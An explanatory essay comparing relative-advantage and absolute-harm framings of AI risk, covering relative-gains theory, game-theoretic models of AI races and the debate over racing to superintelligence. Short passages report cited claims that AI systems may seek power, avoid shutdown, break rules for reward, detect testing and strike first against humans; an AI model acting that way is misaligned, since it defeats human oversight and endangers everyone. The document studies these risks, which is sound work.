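# Relative Advantage and Absolute Harm: Two Ways of Framing AI Risk in Policy

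## What the two framings claim

Governments regulate, subsidise and restrict artificial intelligence (AI) partly because they think it is dangerous, but they have different dangers in mind. Some officials worry that a rival state will have the most capable systems first. Others worry that the systems could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone, whoever builds them. Both groups talk about "AI risk", so it may not be clear at first which danger the author of a speech or strategy paper means. Readers can usually tell by asking whether the danger would disappear if the right side built the system first.

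In the relative-advantage framing, the main danger of AI is that a rival gains power over one's own side. The harm is a loss of position, which the losing side and its allies suffer but the winner does not. A country that falls behind might find its armed forces outmatched, its secrets open and its economy dependent on someone else's AI. Success means staying ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes US President Donald Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign that a racing narrative has taken hold in the United States. In the most ambitious version of this framing, the goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

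People who answer no hold the absolute-harm framing, in which the main danger is a catastrophe that harms everyone, including the builders and their fellow citizens, whoever builds the system. Success means preventing the catastrophe, and the order in which countries reach a given level of capability matters only if it affects how likely the catastrophe is.

In the relative-advantage framing, the danger depends on who is speaking. In Washington it is a Chinese lead, and in Beijing it is an American one. In the absolute-harm framing, the danger is the same in both capitals. This matters for diplomacy because governments that describe a danger the same way have an obvious reason to negotiate about it, and that reason is harder to find when each sees the other as the danger.

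Some dangers don't fit neatly into either framing. If a small group used a widely available model to design a pathogen, winning an AI race would not by itself let any state prevent it, but who has the model would still matter a great deal. If a war started because one power was about to pull ahead, it would kill people on both sides, but rivalry would have caused it. Most of the disputed policies involve at least one of these cases, which is one reason people who agree on the framing still disagree on what to do.

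### The systems and what could go wrong with them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Companies build them by running enormous computations on large amounts of data, and for at least a decade, more data and computing power have steadily improved performance. The computations need advanced chips, which few firms can make. Unlike software, chips are physical and easy to count, so they are the part of the process that a government can most easily withhold from another country. Governments do this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chip-making equipment or models to named countries. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States.

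Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot take the parameters back once people have copied them.

Two kinds of catastrophe recur in the absolute-harm literature: misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example to invent new biological weapons. In loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes in ways people cannot stop or correct. The worry about control starts with training. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers learn little about why the system behaves well. The system might then act quite differently after training.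 It need not be hostile to be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues repeat Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant and has nothing against ants. They add the common argument that more power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system would have a reason to seek them and to avoid being switched off.

As evidence of how likely this is, Rendall and colleagues cite current systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and frontier models that can often tell when someone is testing them. They report that in a 2023 survey, forty percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found no grounds for extreme confidence either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or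 that it poses none. The absolute-harm framing does not require certainty, only a probability of harm high enough to outweigh what a country might lose by being careful. People with the same values can disagree about that probability.

### Relative and absolute gains

The contrast between "relative" and "absolute" comes from an older argument among scholars of international relations. Both sides start from anarchy, meaning that no government stands above states to enforce their promises. Liberal institutionalists hold that states can cooperate anyway, because each mainly wants to be better off than it was (its absolute gain) and international institutions can supply information and make promises more credible. Realists reply that a state must also consider how much it gains compared with its partner (its relative gain). The realist Kenneth Waltz argued that insecure states must ask "Who will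 gain more?" before cooperating for mutual gain, because a partner that gets two thirds of the gain may use it to damage or destroy them.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, turned this worry into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

In the formula U = V − k(W − V), V is what the state gets from a deal, W is what its partner gets, and k is how much the state minds the gap between them. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose a deal brings the state 3 and its partner 5. If k is 0.5, the gap of 2 lowers the deal's value from 3 to 2, and the state accepts. If k is 2, the same gap lowers the value to −1, and the state refuses, although it would have been 3 better off. The state accepts this deal if k is below 1.5 and refuses it if k is higher.

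Grieco thought k was above zero even among allies, and the cases in the article's notes come from trade and money rather than war. According to the accounts Grieco cites, Europe's plan for an economic and monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden and West Germany was gaining too much. Grieco also insisted that realist states are "defensive positionalists", which fear that others will pull ahead but do not necessarily want to pull ahead themselves.

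The formula does not quite match Grieco's verbal rule, under which a state turns down, leaves or sharply limits any arrangement that benefits its partners more than itself, however large its own gain. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, tested the formula against that rule with a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. The first state would refuse under the rule, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7(35) = 0.5, so the state accepts. The same mismatch appears in the example above with k = 0.5. The formula is therefore better for describing how much a state cares about its partner's share, from near indifference to something like obsession, than for proving that cooperation must fail, and the useful question is what determines that level of concern.

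Duncan Snidal answered the realists in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991). He found that concern for relative gains does obstruct cooperation between two states, but that the obstacle shrinks when there are more than two. When there are many states, one that refuses every slightly unequal bargain falls behind the others, which keep trading among themselves. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions. The result is less comforting for AI, because people who speak of an AI race usually mean one between the United States and China, and Snidal agreed with the realists about the two-state case.

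Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) argued that the two schools should have traced their disagreement to the constraints states face rather than to what states want. A partner's larger gain is a threat if the partner can convert it into military strength and then use that strength. A state has to refuse unequal deals it would otherwise like when the likely losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, but with the same preferences it can accept those deals when the losses would be too great for anyone to try it. On this account, k is a result to be explained rather than a fixed trait of states. Steven Miller's *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes that scholars who argue over whether states "are" one kind or the other are arguing about their own assumptions, and that no evidence will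 settle the argument.

Miller also explains why the usual liberal reply, which relies on repetition, may not help. In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected. With the payoffs Miller uses, two players who defect in all three rounds lose 15 each, and two who cooperate lose only 3 each, so players who expect to meet again have something to protect. But if one player can eliminate the other, there is no next round. Much of the disagreement about racing is a factual dispute over whether AI could give a state that kind of power. Those who expect a decisive strategic advantage think it could, perhaps by letting the leader find a rival's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat such schemes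 even if a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) devised them. If Fearon is right, then on Powell's reasoning a state has much less reason to fear that its rival will gain more.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in a race even if neither wants to dominate the other. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article gave the idea its standard form, argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, a peaceful state can protect itself and show that it is peaceful. If attack is easier and the weapons look alike, even a peaceful state has reason to arm fast and fear the worst.

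AI seems to fit the second condition poorly, because the same model can find a software flaw for people who want to repair it and for people who want to exploit it. Inspectors also cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, and Rendall and colleagues expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Analysts disagree about the first condition. Some expect AI to favour attackers, for instance through new biological weapons, while others expect defenders to catch up.

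Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, adds a mechanism that works even when neither side doubts the other's intentions. Because arms cost money, a state that arms to deter its rival benefits less from peace. This makes attack relatively more tempting for that state, so the rival has to arm more in turn. Better information helps with the classic version of the dilemma but would not by itself remove this mechanism.

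Institutionalists nonetheless put information first as a remedy. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, point out that realist policy often rests on worst-case guesses, and that institutions can give governments something better to act on by disclosing, for example, what allies spend on their forces. They accept that relative gains can matter, and that they matter more when there are few major powers or when military technology favours attack, conditions that may both hold for AI.

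### Why absolute harm differs from absolute gains

The absolute-harm framing differs from the liberal side of this debate, and the two can lead to opposite policies. Someone who thinks in absolute gains sees AI as a source of wealth and may want it to spread as fast as possible because everyone profits, while someone who thinks in absolute harm may want to slow it down.

Grieco's formula shows how the two framings differ. Suppose a catastrophe costs each of two states 100. The gap between them is zero, so k drops out, and each state is at −100 however much it cares about the gap. Now suppose the catastrophe hits the rival harder, with V at −100 and W at −160. With k = 2, the formula gives −100 + 120 = 20, so the state should welcome the disaster. Nobody who holds the absolute-harm framing would accept that answer. If the catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent loss of control, no one is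 left to enjoy the higher rank, so rank cannot offset the shared loss. Miller argues that any good worth fighting over is divisible, so that a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other, but extinction is not divisible in that way.

A shared danger also changes the alternative to a deal. Lieshout objected that Grieco had left out the status quo, and argued that a state may loathe its ally profiting more from an alliance and still join if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. In the earlier example, a state with k = 2 refuses a deal that brings it 3 and the other state 5, because it values the deal at −1. If refusing also leaves a chance of the catastrophe that costs each side 100, and the deal would remove that chance, refusal is worth less than −1 once the chance exceeds 1 percent, and the same state should sign. At a chance of 10 percent, only a state with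 k above 6.5 would still refuse.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a distinction that debates about AI tend to blur. How much a government minds its rival's gain is at least partly a question of values, while how likely the catastrophe is, and whether a given agreement would make it less likely, are questions of fact. A hawk and a dove could agree on how much China's gain matters and still disagree about the 1 percent figure.

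### Holding both, or neither

The two framings are compatible, and many people hold both. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake one's own country, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the systems it builds. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could take the world from anarchy to hierarchy, but an AI that escaped human control might end up at the top. They also describe a security dilemma between people and machines, in which people fear that an AI will gain power over them, the AI expects them to shut it down, and each has a reason to strike first.

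Anyone who accepts both framings faces a trade-off, because the same act can reduce one danger and increase the other. Shortening testing, for example, may protect a lead but raise the risk of an accident. Formal models of AI races are attempts to quantify this trade-off. Some strategists deny that it exists because they think the likely winner is also the more careful developer.

Other critics want neither framing to set the agenda, because both draw attention away from the harms AI does now and from the power of the companies that make it. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp argue against the catastrophe framing. They write for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they oppose multiplying a small, subjective probability of extinction by a vast number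 of future lives, because discrimination or election misinformation can then never weigh as much. They also think this style of argument suits the industry, since a company can fund research on a hypothetical superintelligence and look responsible without answering for anything its products do today. And they suggest that rights violations could lead to catastrophe more slowly, by eroding democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against any large threat.

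A version of the complaint about companies also applies to the rivalry half. If the country must beat China, rules that slow its companies start to look like help for the enemy. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

The objection to extinction arithmetic applies only to arguments that rest on trillions of future lives. Someone who counts only the people alive today would still have ample reason to fear a catastrophe that could kill most of them, provided the probability is not tiny. The point about attention and money is harder to answer, because officials have limited time, and a legislature busy with an AI race or extinction risk may never address a welfare office's use of a faulty algorithm.

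## What formal models of an AI race show

Economists and AI researchers have modeled the trade-off between speed and safety as mathematical games. The players are companies or countries that want to win and to avoid a catastrophe, and going faster makes both winning and catastrophe more likely. Each player's calculation includes both relative advantage, which is the value of beating a rival, and absolute harm, which is the damage from a disaster that every player suffers.

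### Safety as a cost in the race

Most later modellers cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome depends only on the winner's AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

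A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team rates a rival's safe victory than its own. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the teams' capabilities usually differ widely, and a team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point, which seldom changes the winner. When µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally capable and the most careless one wins, so they all drop their precautions.

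Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. (They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, since teams knew their budgets but not how hard the problem was.) Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ on average. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

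s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ/(en) is above 1. Below that ceiling, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the level of safety.

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they would probably lose anyway, and so would seldom suffer the consequences of skipping precautions.

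If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, ∆. The second team could overtake by setting its own safety slightly more than ∆ below the leader's, but this is no longer worth the danger once the leader's safety is down to ∆/e. The leader therefore chooses that level of safety, which means it takes almost no precautions when a rival is close behind.

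With µ set at 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team without information bears the extra danger of cutting safety every time it wins, but the cut helps it only if the race is close. Once teams can see that the race is close, they know that cutting safety will decide it. Whether private or public knowledge is safer depends on enmity and on µ. When skill matters a great deal, private knowledge is safer, because a reckless team can then win only if every team is weak, whereas with public knowledge there only needs to be a close second.

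Extra teams raise the risk in every case in the table, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the best of many teams is rarely a weak one. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Armstrong and colleagues gave this result little emphasis. They recommended merging teams, building trust between them and favouring lines of research in which carelessness adds little speed.

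### How much enmity justifies racing

A simpler calculation, with invented probabilities, shows how enmity affects a policy choice. Suppose racing gives a country an 80 percent chance of finishing first and carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Holding back lowers these chances to 40 percent and 10 percent. The calculation uses Armstrong and colleagues' values for the outcomes: 1 for the country's own safe victory, 1 − e for the rival's, where e is the level of enmity, and 0 for catastrophe.

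If the country races, there is a 70 percent chance that no catastrophe happens. In that case it wins 80 percent of the time and its rival wins 20 percent of the time, so racing is worth

0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2(1 − e)) = 0.7(1 − 0.2e)

By the same steps, restraint is worth 0.9(1 − 0.6e), so racing is better only when e is above 0.5. An official with e = 0.2 values racing at 0.67 and restraint at 0.79, and holds back, while one with e = 0.8 values racing at 0.59 and restraint at 0.47, and races. They recommend opposite policies even though they agree about every probability. e plays roughly the same role as k in Grieco's formula for relative gains, except that e measures the rival's victory against a catastrophe as well as against one's own success.

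Factual beliefs can be just as decisive. If racing carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 30, only enmity above about 0.91 justifies it. If the chance is 12 percent, only two points more than under restraint, an enmity of 0.06 is enough. If racing raises the chance of winning only from 40 to 50 percent, no enmity up to 1 justifies a 30 percent risk. Even an official with e = 1, who considers a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe, should hold back once the chance of catastrophe from racing passes 55 percent, because restraint still leaves a fair chance of winning.

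The choice of e reflects a forecast as well as values, because how bad a rival's victory would be depends on what the rival would do with it. Two people who care equally about liberty could choose very different numbers if one expects a victorious China to dominate other countries and the other expects it to sell them software.

### When both sides choose

The calculation above treats the rival's behaviour as given. In a game, each side's best choice depends on the other's. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two countries racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The country that develops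 AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

Accelerating while the other side holds back therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is larger, the game is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

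Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 1.2. These numbers are again invented. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Cost c = 1 | Cost c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| It accelerates alone | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both accelerate | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| It holds back alone | 4.8 | 3.8 |

With c at 1, a country that trusts its rival to hold back still gains 0.2 by accelerating. With c at 2, it loses 0.8 by accelerating, so it has no reason to break a deal that its rival is keeping. But in both columns, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too. This would be true even if c were 100, because one accelerating country imposes the whole cost on both, and the other country's choice doesn't change it.

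This feature depends on the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger of its own, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limits. If the second country added more than 1.2 of extra harm in the example, the best reply to a racing rival would be to hold back. So whether two reckless programmes are much more dangerous than one is an important factual question for anyone who says that a country must race because its rival is racing.

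*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further in the same direction. It describes a "suicide region" in which competitors invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether they wait. This result depends on the premise that the follower faces certain doom, which makes even a slim chance of surviving as the leader better. In the terms of the earlier illustration, enmity is 1 and restraint means certain defeat, so restraint is worth nothing and any risk short of certainty is worth taking. The paper also finds that well-designed legal liability can deter unsafe deployment, because it imposes a cost on the developer that its rivals do not share.

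*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes, as many supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. It concludes that a race would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the systems and damage to liberal democracy. States would then prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, and would race only for fear that the other side will. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, and it corresponds to the column with the higher cost in the RAND example. In a trust dilemma, the obstacle to a deal is doubt about the other side's behaviour, and inspection could remove that doubt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would still want to cheat, so a deal would need penalties as well as inspection.

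Abraham and colleagues also examine a race that continues over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect smaller returns from the AI they have. If each country commits to one pace from the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

where C is a country's return per round when both hold back and F is its return when it accelerates alone. Take the case above with c = 1, where the temptation to accelerate is 0.2. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to pay only about 0.02 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 90 percent, it has to pay 1.8 more. A government that thinks AGI is very near therefore has less reason to keep a bargain in a prisoner's dilemma.

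Countries can also respond to each other's past conduct, for instance by holding back until the other side accelerates and then accelerating permanently. This threat can sustain restraint even when a country would gain from cheating in a single round, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the other side can see the cheating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper on the United States and China, adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

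### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

The United States has several frontier AI companies, so even a government concerned only with China has to decide whether it wants many developers or few. The models give different results on this question because they differ in a few assumptions.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom and delays AGI's arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so the industry moves faster and doom becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI's arrival to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to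 favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

The effect of extra resources changes at the same critical number of firms. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in an industry with few firms they can lower the chance of doom, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed. Limits on computing power could then raise the risk. In a crowded industry, extra resources make doom more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see some merit in combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. They also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

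Polborn, one of the three, had reached the opposite result about the number of competitors a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) lets each player choose how far to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize. The technology destroys everyone if any player's restrictions are looser than an unknown threshold, so the danger depends only on the least careful player's choice. A single developer would be safest and two rivals are the worst case, but adding more rivals makes the outcome less reckless.

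The reason is that a slight relaxation of the rules changes the winner less often in a crowded contest. In Polborn's equations, this effect is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The benefit of relaxing therefore shrinks as players join, while the loss from a catastrophe stays large. Polborn's condition for an equilibrium implies that two rivals are worse than three only when the most reckless player would gain less by winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, with both compared to losing without a catastrophe. In the terms Armstrong and colleagues use, that means an enmity below 0.5, and above that level a third rival makes matters worse.

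Polborn's result also depends heavily on the assumption of a single threshold. Under this assumption, if the technology is safe at a given setting, it is safe for everyone, so ten careful laboratories are no more dangerous than one. If each laboratory could have its own accident, more laboratories would mean more danger even if none became more reckless. The result therefore fits dangers in the technology itself better than dangers from mistakes by the people who run it.

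Polborn also finds that all players end up with equally lax restrictions, and that how lax depends only on the player who values winning most. A cautious player that stayed stricter than the others would lose ground in the contest without making anyone safer. If players believe that a small technical lead is almost sure to decide the contest, they all drop every restriction, even when there is hardly any enmity between them and they all value winning very little compared with survival.

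Competition can even delay deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush to release a product to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait so that a rival runs the risky experiment for them. Rushing is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

### Races in which players can respond

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows this response, and its results on information are very different. In its model, two firms keep advancing until they stop for good, and the danger grows with the more advanced firm's technology. Once both have stopped, no new danger arises, and they keep the profits from what they have built.

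If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither develops its technology past a definite limit. At that limit, further profits no longer justify the risk, so a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. A firm can therefore stop there, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses ground for too long, and there are equilibria in which both firms race on until disaster is certain.

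Trust also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm suspects that its rival might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms could either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. Better monitoring does not always help. If a firm will learn quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, the temptation to wait can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, though even faster detection restores it.

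*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can pause and resume at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the leader's capability gets ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At middling levels, both racing and a slowdown are stable, and at high levels only a slowdown is. In the slowdown, the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety knowledge, even though its rival may catch up. Faster safety research and greater patience make the slowdown easier to sustain. It is harder to sustain if firms can hide the capabilities of their internal systems until release, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts.

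The finding that ignorance is safest holds when teams would learn only how close the race is and cannot respond to each other's moves. Policymakers could easily misread it as a case for secrecy, but information that also reveals whether a rival is keeping to a slowdown can make restraint possible. Real disclosures may do both, as when a laboratory publishes test results that show both its care and how far ahead it is.

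The size of the danger also matters more in Fudenberg and Koh's model than in the suicide region, because the leader can lower the shared risk by pausing and its rival has its own reasons to avoid disaster. In the suicide region, one side's restraint doesn't change the risk, so a bigger catastrophe gives that side no more reason to be careful.

### How much of the speed is rivalry?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of a race comes from the wish to win and how much from indifference to the harm that speed does to others. In the model, three laboratories pass through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys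 the value of all three, but each considers only its own share of the loss.

When laboratories race, they complete the period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4 percent. More safety research without a limit on speed would help much less. If every laboratory had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54 percent. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves little, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

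When Gan removes the contest for the prize first, over 90 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. The contest accounts for a smaller share if Gan first makes each laboratory count the harm to the others. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent if full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75. On these figures, rivalry causes much of the added risk, but laboratories with no wish to beat each other would still go somewhat too fast.

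The 18 months and the 75 percent, however, are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calls illustrative. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how much an earlier arrival must improve a laboratory's odds of winning the prize for it to choose that share. At that level of spending, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative danger by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for others' losses explain forgoing only 0.0075 of that reduction, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Laboratories that believe the danger is much smaller than in Gan's scenario might choose the same speed with much less rivalry.

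Gan again finds that the effect of adding competitors depends on how danger adds up across laboratories. If the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many laboratories share it, each additional laboratory makes the others race harder. If each laboratory adds its own fixed danger, laboratories may individually slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

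### The numbers a government would need

None of these papers measures what the United States or China would gain from being first, or how much a faster pace would add to the danger. In the RAND example, moving c from 1 to 2 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and governments cannot determine from the available evidence which value is closer to the truth. The models are more useful for checking an argument than for choosing a policy. Policymakers can ask an official who says the rival's racing leaves no choice whether a second racer adds danger, and ask one who wants a unilateral pause why the rival would follow.

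Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger alike, and they note that this may be false. Suppose that in their game one government believes c is 1 and the other believes c is 2. The first accelerates whatever the other does. The second would have kept a deal, but its best reply to an accelerating rival is to accelerate, so the less worried government determines the outcome for both. This can happen even if the two governments want to win equally.

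Most of the models also concern companies that maximise profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, but a company that loses a race loses money, while a state might fear for its independence. A state is also not a single player, since its leaders, armed forces and companies may rate a rival's victory quite differently, and the models do not specify whose enmity to count.

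Abraham and colleagues assume, as in the illustration with e, that acceleration is equally dangerous whichever country wins. People who make the safer-leader argument reject that assumption. They argue that racing lowers the risk because the likely winner is more careful than its rival.

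## The strategists' case for racing and the replies

The safer-leader argument belongs to a larger case for racing, whose best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China does. The argument has four premises:

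1. Superintelligence may give the first country to control it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. China will try to build it whatever the United States does.
3. A Chinese victory would be very bad.
4. A country with a comfortable lead can spend some of it on safety.

The first three premises are enough for a government that cares only about its relative position. The premise about safety is meant for people who fear a catastrophe more than they fear China, and it lets supporters of racing present speed as a form of caution.

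### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner compares the advantage to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 for Iraq. If vast numbers of automated researchers compressed a century of military invention into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

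Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome those too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the country, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

Fearon gives detailed reasons for doubting this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. AI could cancel that protection only by making possible either a first strike that destroys all of an enemy's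 nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could give a leader a reliable estimate of success. The defender can also keep making the strike harder by using decoys and random movements, or by moving its submarines to a large lake, where enemy ships cannot follow. Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that no longer trusts its missiles could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

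Fearon concedes that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat all these measures, but does not think this possibility supports racing. If superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, no system of accountability could make one's own government safe with it. The rational policy would then be to destroy superintelligence projects everywhere.

Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This analogy is a good reason to distrust any list of countermeasures, including Fearon's, but it is not evidence that the advantage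 would be decisive. It also makes it harder to believe that any government could control such a system.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) raise a different doubt, about whether the leader would be far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. A country with the thirtieth generation of advanced AI might dominate one with the fifteenth but not one with the twenty-ninth, and large leads are hard to keep. Competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's answers, or steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level withstands a high-priority operation by a powerful state, and they put AI companies at level two or three.

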